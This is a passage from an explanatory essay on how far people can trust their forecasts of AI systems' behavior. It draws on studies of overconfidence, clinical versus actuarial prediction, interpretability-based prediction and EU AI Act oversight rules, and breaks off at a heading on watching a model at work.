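A predictor who has found the useful part of an explanation and given it the right weight still has to decide how far to trust the resulting forecast. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp studied how people's confidence in their judgments changes as they learn more about a case. He had 32 clinical psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates read the life history of a man called Joseph Kidd in four stages. After each stage, these judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behavior and attitudes, each with five options, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The history did not state the answers, so the judges had to infer them from their impression of Kidd.

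| What the judges had just read | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few facts about Kidd | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| His childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| The army and afterward | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

By the end, the judges expected to have about 13 answers right but had only seven, and guessing would have given them five. Their probabilities had become less accurate, even though slightly more of their answers were right. If every judge had stated the average confidence for every answer, the Brier penalty would have risen from 0.198 after the first stage to 0.263 after the last.

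Although their accuracy did not improve, the judges also changed fewer answers as they read on, which we would expect of people who were getting closer to the truth.

The study used only one case and one hard test. The judges scored so close to chance throughout that the questions may have been unanswerable from a life history, and careful reading might have helped more with a different case. The results are therefore weak evidence about how accurate clinicians are in general. They are better evidence about confidence, which rose by almost 20 points while accuracy stayed near chance.

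Later research is slightly more favorable to clinicians. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in diagnoses, predictions of violence and similar judgments. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). If 50% of all judgments were right, a correlation of that size would mean that the more confident half were right 57.5% of the time and the less confident half 42.5%.

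So a clinician's confidence is some guide to accuracy. But a correlation can't show whether confidence is too high overall, because adding 20 points to every confidence rating would leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation was also weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did and as anyone monitoring an AI system would.

### Why a story is convincing

Extra statistics made Slovic's handicappers more confident, so any added information may raise confidence. Explanations seem to have a further effect. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and finds that doing so made them more confident it was true. Koehler proposes that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits what they know. On this account, the assumption changes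 how they see the problem, how they judge the evidence and what they look for next, so they give other possibilities less weight.

The people in those experiments came up with the explanations themselves. According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently shown that giving people an explanation raises their confidence too.

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's debt as the reason. A reader checks a few earlier rejections and finds that most of those applicants had debts. This seems to confirm the explanation, but most of them probably had low incomes too, so the check would have gone equally well if the model had given income as the reason. The check therefore provides no evidence for one explanation over the other.

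An explanation can also make a forecast seem more likely by making it more specific. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during 1983, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone.

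An added detail is more likely to mislead people when it helps to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The error is also much rarer when the question asks for numbers of people instead of probabilities.

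Someone who has read that a model refuses requests because they mention weapons may think "it will refuse this request because of the weapon" is likelier than "it will refuse this request", even though the second prediction would also be correct if the model refused for another reason.

This is compatible with dilution, which looks like the opposite effect, if a detail's influence depends on whether it fits the story, as Peters and Rothbart's results suggest. An explanation of an AI system's decision normally consists of details that fit, because it is meant to make the decision seem reasonable.

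### Overrating one's grasp of a mechanism

People are especially prone to overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's 2002 experiments showing this. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they wrote their own explanations. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of movies.

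One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. Someone who gets good results from a chatbot every day could easily make this mistake.

Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so the drop in ratings doesn't always mean that people have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest.

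### Examples, rules and reasons against

Like explanations, examples might raise confidence. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, expected a handful of labeled examples to make people overconfident, and ran eight experiments to show it. In the first, people studied ten handwriting samples for five minutes, then judged whether ten new ones came from Americans or Europeans. People who studied labeled samples were right 77% of the time and 74.5% confident, compared with 53% and 64.5% for those who studied unlabeled ones. The labels therefore raised confidence by 10 percentage points and accuracy by 24.

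The researchers were disappointed to find the same result in a task about diagnosing ulcers. They then tried stock charts, from which they thought nobody could learn anything in half an hour. People who had been told how four stocks later performed predicted new ones with 49% accuracy and 64% confidence, compared with 44% and 67% for people who had not been told. So the useless examples did not add to overconfidence, which was already high. On the hard tasks, people who had studied no examples were just as overconfident.

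Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that people can nearly always think of some rule, such as that a certain medical term sounds malignant, and that thinking of one "carries with it a conviction that the rule has some validity". Warnings did not help much. When people were told that a task might be impossible and that they could answer 50% every time if they felt totally uncertain, only six of 76 did so. An explanation of an AI system gives the reader a ready-made rule, which presumably carries at least as much conviction as one they invented.

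Thinking about reasons for being wrong works somewhat better. In the first experiment of *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 68 people answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. They answered one set normally and another after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Listing reasons raised accuracy from 62.9% to 66.9% and lowered average confidence from 72.0% to 69.7%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about nine points to three.

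A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, each person wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each:

| Reasons written down | Excess confidence before | Excess confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Only writing a reason against their own answer clearly improved people's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right. Even then, the drop in average overconfidence was small enough to be chance. Koriat and colleagues think a reason in favor changed nothing because people had already thought of it. People found reasons against their own answer hard to produce, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of 66 people because they wrote mostly supporting reasons instead.

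In the ratings from the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave against it. Most self-explanations by AI models list reasons for the answer the model gave. Readers who judge by the strength of those reasons will be confident whenever those reasons are strong, even when the next case contains good reasons for a different answer.

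### Trusting an answer and predicting one

In studies of AI explanations, "confidence" can mean a person's confidence in the system's answer or in their own prediction of what the system will do. A person can have either kind without the other. We trust a calculator's answer to a long multiplication without being able to predict it. Someone who knows a model's habits may be certain that it will repeat a common misconception and equally certain that the misconception is false.

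In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now long out of date, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

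The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People distinguished the two 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

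An honest statement of certainty did help. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's ratings were closer to the true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The study probably overstates how much people overrate these models in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set. Anyone who expected a typical mix of questions would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions doesn't affect the comparison between long and short explanations, since people saw both for the same questions.

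None of this measures whether people could predict the models, but misplaced trust in a system's answers can easily lead to bad predictions of those answers. Someone convinced that a model is competent will tend to predict that it will answer correctly every time, and will be wrong whenever the model makes a mistake.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) measured something closer to the confidence that matters for prediction by asking people how well they understood a model that estimated the risk of loan default. In one of their two studies, 107 crowd workers looked at 16 loan requests with the model's estimates. They then used a table whose colored shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. After that, they described how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their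 results.

Participants' average rating of their own understanding, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.33 before they saw the explanatory shading to 4.75 afterward. It hardly changed after they described the model in writing and took an eight-question test, but fell to 3.64, below its starting level, when they learned their scores. They had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

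A second group of 40 people, recruited through a university, skipped the first look without explanations but did the other tasks with a moderator present. They spent more than twice as long as the crowd workers exploring the table, and their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to describe the model. They did slightly better than the crowd workers on the test, with an average of 2.85 right answers, but were less confident in their predictions.

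The shading may not be the only cause of the crowd workers' first increase. They had also had more time with the model by then, and the new table let them collect examples by inventing borrowers and seeing the model's estimates. Chromik and colleagues also did not test how well people predicted the model without explanations, so the shading may have improved accuracy somewhat. Still, the study shows that people who felt they understood the model fairly well could predict it only a little better than chance, and that most of them did not notice until they saw their scores.

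The most direct evidence comes from Hong and Roth's volunteers, who rated their confidence in each prediction. With explanations, their confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. But a rating of four out of five doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The volunteers may have been too cautious before they read the explanations, in which case some of the increase was justified. Oskamp avoided this problem sixty years ago by asking for percentages, which can be compared directly with the share of correct answers.

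## When an explanation does add predictive value

A single fact can sometimes justify ignoring even a good formula. In an example of Meehl's that Recht retells, a table of past behavior gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the probability near zero.

In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl explained why this fact is so safe to use. The formula leaves it out only because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the cases used to build the formula. Anyone can check whether the leg is broken. A huge number of past cases confirm that a broken leg is nearly certain to limit mobility, and the effect doesn't reverse for some kinds of people. Predicting that the professor will stay home doesn't require a disputed theory either. Meehl advised clinicians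 to override a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

Some facts about AI systems come close to this standard. If a model usually gives the right weather forecast but its web access is down today, we can expect it to fail. Most explanations are much less clear. When a model lists normal cholesterol as one of five reasons for its answer, we can't easily check whether that is true, and the effect of raising the cholesterol may depend on the other four.

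### When overriding a formula pays

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and someone reverses a share s of them. A reversal corrects the prediction if the formula was wrong and spoils it if the formula was right. If the formula is wrong in a share w of the reversed cases, then:

Change in accuracy = s × w − s × (1 − w) = s × (2w − 1)

This is positive only when w is above one half, so overriding helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. A formula that is right 80% of the time is wrong in 20% of cases on average, so the person has to find cases where its error rate is at least two and a half times that. The table shows what happens when someone reverses ten of its predictions in 100:

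| Formula's error rate in the ten cases | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (cases picked at random) | 2 | 8 | 74% |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 78% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 82% |

Someone who can pick out cases where a formula is twice as error-prone as usual has insight into its weaknesses, but overriding the formula in those cases still lowers accuracy. The more accurate the formula, the harder it is to improve on it this way. If a formula is right 95% of the time, its error rate in the chosen cases has to be more than ten times the average before overriding it helps.

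Experts seem to override formulas far too often. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. In one study they describe, clinicians used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and in 75% when they also saw the formula's conclusion, so they would have done better still by always accepting it. Reversing one in eight of the formula's diagnoses at random would also have lowered its accuracy to about 75%. Dawes and colleagues thought that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might do better than it did, but nobody had properly tested this.

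Weaker evidence is enough to help a forecaster who states probabilities. Evidence that raises the chance of a changed answer from 20% to 33% justifies a small adjustment to the forecast, but someone who switched to predicting a change would be wrong two times in three.

### When the explanation is true and exact

Researchers rarely know whether an explanation of a real model is true, so Mills and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on an artificial model they had built. The artificial model answered the same kind of question as their real models, with five blanks that different phrases could fill. It gave each phrase a score and each blank a weight, then added up the weighted scores and converted the total into a probability of "yes".

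GPT-4 saw examples of the model's answers, and in two conditions it also saw an explanation. The verbal explanation described roughly how much each blank mattered, whether it pushed toward "yes" or "no", and which phrases had the highest and lowest scores. The exact explanation gave the weights and the scores of all the phrases in the record. Neither covered the phrases that appeared only in the test.

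| What the forecast rests on | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with examples only | 0.54 |
| The model's average answer (base rate) | 0.41 |
| A logistic regression fitted to past answers | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 with examples and the verbal explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with examples and the exact weights | 0.16 |

The drop in error from 0.54 to 0.30 makes the verbal explanation look more useful than it was, because GPT-4 with examples alone did worse than the base rate. With the verbal explanation, the error was only 0.05 lower than the regression's. The exact weights cut the regression's error by more than half.

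The researchers could write such an exact account only because they had designed the model, and nobody can yet write one for a large language model. An exact account also helps only a predictor who can do the arithmetic. The people who saw all eight weights of the apartment-price model did not predict its outputs any better.

### When the new case lies outside the record

If a new input falls among examples of a system's past behavior, a predictor can estimate the system's response from the nearest ones. For inputs further away, many different rules may fit the examples equally well but give different answers. Knowing which rule the system follows would then let the predictor choose between those answers, which no number of similar examples would allow.

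Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small neural networks to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like (())). A network could therefore classify them all correctly either by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers only for strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order.

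All the networks learned to classify the ordinary strings almost perfectly, so their answers to those strings were nearly the same, but their answers to the new ones differed. Some counted parentheses and some leaned toward checking the nesting. Another 18 relied on whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis, which they had not done with ordinary strings.

To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined its attention, which is how much weight it gives to each position in the string. Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. This distinction matters for nesting but not for counting, so the researchers predicted that these networks would check the nesting. They also tried one predictor that used general attention statistics and another that used only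 details of how each network was built and trained, such as its number of layers. The latter works like a base rate for networks of the same design.

The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Predictor | Designs already on record | Designs not on record |
|---|---|---|
| How the network was built and trained | 0.95 | 0.54 |
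| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The base rate predicted best for familiar designs, and there was little reason to look inside those networks, but it was almost useless for unfamiliar designs, where the internal evidence kept much of its predictive value. The researchers could score only six unfamiliar designs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they found a similar result in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. Those networks all had the same design, so a base rate for the design could not have distinguished between them. An attention pattern predicted, with a score of 0.76, which grammatical rule they followed.

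This is good evidence that internal information can help predict behavior in new cases, but it doesn't show that the predictor needs to know what causes the behavior. When the researchers made the networks spread their attention evenly, those with the most common type of nesting-related head became better at checking the nesting. The head had been a sign of the rule even though it interfered with it.

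We would also learn more from testing a network on the string ))(( than from any of these predictors. Internal evidence is most useful when we can't run such a test or haven't thought of it.

### Known mechanisms in a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that knowing the causes of a model's behavior improved predictions. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly after a change that should not have affected its answer. One task asked whether an item's price fell between two limits, and the altered version used a different currency format. Researchers already knew the steps the model takes to solve such problems and where in the network it stores the intermediate results.

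The best method took the intermediate result from the new question and inserted it while the model was processing other questions it had answered correctly. If the answers changed as the known steps implied, the model had probably handled the new question properly. This method was the most accurate on eight of ten altered tasks. With the new currency format, it scored 0.856 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence.

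The method's advantage depends on knowing the mechanism behind the model's answers. That mechanism is poorly understood for ordinary questions from MMLU, an exam that covers many subjects, and there the method scored 0.785 while the model's confidence scored 0.810. The method also examines the model as it processes the question, so it checks an answer rather than forecasting it.

Early results from a harder task are weaker. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions. In trials on one model, a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points,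 so the first classifier could be little better than guessing. Neither classifier relied on a known mechanism, so these results don't contradict Huang and colleagues. Competitors may well improve on both.

### Explanations that fail on new cases

An explanation developed from the record can have the same gaps as the record. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model in whose training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be responding to "doctor" or to "male". Both explanations fit every training example, but they imply different translations for a female doctor.

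They also describe a real case in which researchers used a model's activity on chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Other features carry over surprisingly well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet using only text also responded to images, though the researchers warn against reading too much into this.

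We can't assume that an account of a mechanism will extrapolate. *Position* (2026) proposes testing the account on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. The string ))(( is such an input for a network that supposedly checks nesting.

### When examples are few

Explanations seem to help most when the predictor has seen few of the system's answers, and Dawes's work on equal weights suggests one reason. At 15 to 20 cases per factor, a formula with five factors needs about 75 to 100 recorded answers before fitted weights are worth using. We can use equal weights without any recorded answers, as long as we know the direction of each factor's effect, which an explanation can provide.

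People can use common sense to guess whether a factor raises or lowers college grades, but common sense is less reliable for AI systems. Few people would guess that a model's loan decisions depend on how formally the applicant writes, let alone whether formality helps or hurts. An explanation that correctly gives the direction of each factor's effect can therefore replace dozens of examples, even if it omits the weights. Once people have enough examples to estimate both the directions and the weights, the explanation adds much less, unless it points out a pattern they overlook, as the heatmaps did in the husky task.

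### When feedback is regular

The notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* points out a puzzle. Experts usually do no better than simple formulas, but other research finds that people judge very well under natural conditions. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, published a joint answer. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, while people who forecast stock prices or distant political events do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

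Readers of AI explanations need feedback to learn what the explanations mean in practice. For example, a model may often cite debt as a reason for its decision but make the same decision when the debt changes. Readers can't discover this from the explanations alone, but they can by checking the model's next answer after each one.

A reader can make hundreds of such checks on an AI system in an afternoon, but an update can make that experience out of date, and rare behaviors provide too little feedback to learn from. Feedback also doesn't guarantee that a person will combine the evidence well, as Goldberg found with judges who received it 861 times.

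### Coding the explanation and letting a formula combine the codes

Einhorn concluded from his 1972 study of pathologists that experts should make the measurements and a formula should combine them. Similarly, a person or a language model could read an explanation of an AI system and code its content, and a formula could then combine those codes with the base rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank wants to predict when a loan model will change its decision after one fact in an application changes. It could proceed as follows:

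1. Collect 1,000 pairs of applications that differ in one fact, with the model's decision on both and its explanation of the first. Suppose the decision changes in 200 pairs, a base rate of 20%.
2. Have a language model code each explanation without seeing the second decision. It records whether the explanation mentions the altered fact, and whether it states a limit that the new value crosses, such as "debt above 40% of income is too high".
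3. Count how often the decision changed for each code.

| What the explanation says | Pairs | Decision changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a limit that the new value crosses | 84 | 60 | 71% |
| Mentions the altered fact, but no such limit | 336 | 80 | 24% |
| Does not mention the altered fact | 580 | 60 | 10% |

This is a small version of Burgess's parole table. Always predicting "no change" is right for 800 of the 1,000 pairs. Predicting a change in the top row corrects 60 errors but introduces 24, raising accuracy to 83.6%. Only the top row passes the test for overriding the "no change" prediction. In the middle row, the explanation mentions the altered fact, which might lead a reader to expect a change, but the decision stays the same three times out of four. Probability estimates improve beyond the top row too, and the average Brier penalty falls from 0.160 to 0.132.

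The bank should then test the table on new pairs, because the rates will look slightly too accurate on the 1,000 pairs used to calculate them. It should also check that the codes improve on a formula that uses only the applications and the model's past decisions.

This method addresses several of the problems readers have. The formula applies the same weights every time, and irrelevant sentences can't dilute the evidence if they aren't coded. Its probabilities come from outcomes, so a well-written explanation can't inflate them. However, the formula can't use a revealing remark that nobody thought to code, and it works only with a record of past outcomes.

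Where a clinic has no record of past outcomes, Grove and Meehl expect a formula based on the pooled opinions of its experts to do at least as well as those experts do now. If the best weights for two populations differ considerably, equal weights usually transfer better than weights fitted to either one. Equal weights may also be a sensible starting point after a model update, until a few hundred new cases have accumulated.

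### Coding the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, divide the work in a similar way, but they code the questions a system has to answer instead of explanations. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. A language model used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 0 (no demand) to 5 (the highest level). For example, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

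The same scales describe what an AI system can do. If a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we should expect it to fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2. This comparison both predicts the failure and explains it. For more accurate forecasts, the researchers fitted a statistical model that learns from a system's past results how the demands combine to affect its success.

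Across 15 language models, these forecasts were better than those of predictors that worked directly from the question text. The advantage was greatest on new tasks and benchmarks, where an explanation is most likely to add to the record. Ratings of general demands presumably carry over because a new kind of question can still require familiar abilities.

The forecasts are about whether a system will answer correctly, which is easier to describe on general scales than which loan it will reject or which request it will refuse. But the rating procedure could be adapted. In *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o follows a detailed rubric to rate, from 0 to 5, how much an ability contributes to success on each task. A similar rubric could rate how decisive an explanation makes each factor sound, and comparing those ratings with the record would show how much weight they deserve.

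## Overseeing AI systems through their explanations

The bank in the last example could score a thousand explanations before relying on any of them. Most people who oversee AI systems have to rely on explanations without that kind of track record. A loan officer reads an explanation to decide whether to approve a single recommendation. A developer reads a sample of explanations to decide whether to release a model. A monitoring team reads them while the model works, looking for the rare action that someone should stop. Explanations that fail at one of these jobs can still be useful for another.

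### Approving single decisions

A person who approves a recommendation already knows the system's answer, so they have to predict whether it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people did alone, with an AI system's help, and how well the system did alone. It compared results using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

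Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did seeing the system's confidence. It mattered much more whether the person or the system was better at the task to begin with. Two tasks from one research team, with the same interface and similar participants, illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
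| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task can also tell more reliably when to trust the system. This is plausible because overriding a system that detects fake reviews improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, and someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews is unlikely to find such cases.

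The null result for explanations comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks, people and systems. A benefit in some settings could easily disappear in such a comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues expect the effect of an explanation to depend on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. An experiment that gives some people the explanation and withholds it from others provides better evidence.

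Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a study with professional fraud analysts. Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues had analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company, approve or decline past online purchases whose outcomes were known. All the analysts saw the details of each purchase and the model's score. Some also saw an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP (which divides the credit for a prediction among the input's features) or Tree Interpreter. None of the three improved the analysts' decisions.

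A later simulation helps explain why. Researchers trained models to predict whether a purchase was fraudulent from the same information an analyst would see, including the explanation. The simulated results agreed with the analysts'. This makes it less likely that the analysts overlooked something useful, since a crowded screen would not cause a trained model to miss it.

The same research group also studied how people match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made most participants feel better informed, but their decisions were worse than those of people who saw no highlights. The researchers then highlighted sentences in the paper that resembled sentences in the reviewer's profile. These highlights improved decisions, although they contained no information about the model. Information about the case may be more useful than information about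 the system to someone who has to approve a decision.

### When a written rationale replaces checking

Feature scores are hard to read, so fluent prose might work better. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Their 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage ideas should advance. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the ideas were submissions to a social-impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with a written rationale.

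The working paper reports that evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to choose what the AI recommended, and that the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. An earlier account, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that on subjective criteria, people followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. On objective criteria there was no significant difference.

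The most recent abstract, for a November 2026 talk listed on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* page, compares the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding the rationales removed the improvement, even though evaluators then followed the recommendations more often. They accepted too many recommendations to reject ideas that the experts would have advanced, and they made fewer correct overrides. The researchers conclude that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the submission.

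The 2025 version is less negative, reporting that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than alone, but that the rationales added no further benefit. The size of the harm may therefore depend on how the researchers measured quality. Also, the benchmark is expert opinion, and nobody knows whether the rejected ideas would have succeeded. One result in the earlier account favors explanations. Evaluators who engaged more closely with the AI's objective reasons for failing an idea overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. An evaluator can check in a minute whether an application lacks a budget, for instance, but not whether an idea lacks promise.

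Explanations can also lead people to override an AI system more often without making the overrides more accurate. In an experiment described in the McCombs School of Business's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI system predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made after seeing job-related words.

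In *Evaluating the False Trust*, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found that only explanations arguing both for and against a language model's answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning traces and justifications written after the answer made people accept answers more often, whether or not they were correct. This agrees with the older finding that writing down a reason against one's own answer reduces overconfidence.

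### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats both human oversight and explanation as safeguards. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit among these. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard it, or stop the system, and should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Global HR Community's *AI Explainability* notes that people also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization that used the system. Under Article 86, this right applies only to decisions that significantly affect the person, and the explanation has to cover only the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

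The oversight requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to a timeline that was last updated in October, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk systems now start on these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring
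- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, listed in Annex I.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the oversight requirement, but the right to an explanation is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

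Neither article specifies how to measure whether an explanation improves oversight. Technical standards could do so, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, and it covered quality management. Until more appear, an employer could try to meet the requirements with the kind of rationale that made evaluators in the field experiment check less.

### Judging a model before release

A developer deciding whether to release a model cares more about how often it will do something harmful than about any single answer. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. A developer who tests 1,000 typical actions has a 37% chance of seeing no harm (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). After 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5%.

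By the same calculation, if n tests find no harmful actions, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Finding none in 10,000 tests is compatible with a rate of three in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 harmful actions in ten million.

Reading explanations of the 10,000 harmless actions can't lower that limit by itself. A developer would first have to show that the explanations of harmless actions differ between models that will later cause harm and models that won't.

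*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model will produce a harmful behavior in response to each test query, even if that probability is tiny, instead of recording only whether the behavior occurred. The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could extend the trend to as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. Their forecasts covered behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

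This is statistical prediction in Meehl's sense, and it uses no explanation. It also has the usual weaknesses, since someone has to name the behavior in advance and the test queries have to resemble the ones users will send.

If people will supervise a model, the developer should test the people and the model together. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* proposes doing this in increasingly difficult situations, because an average improvement can hide rare but severe failures.

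### Watching a model at work

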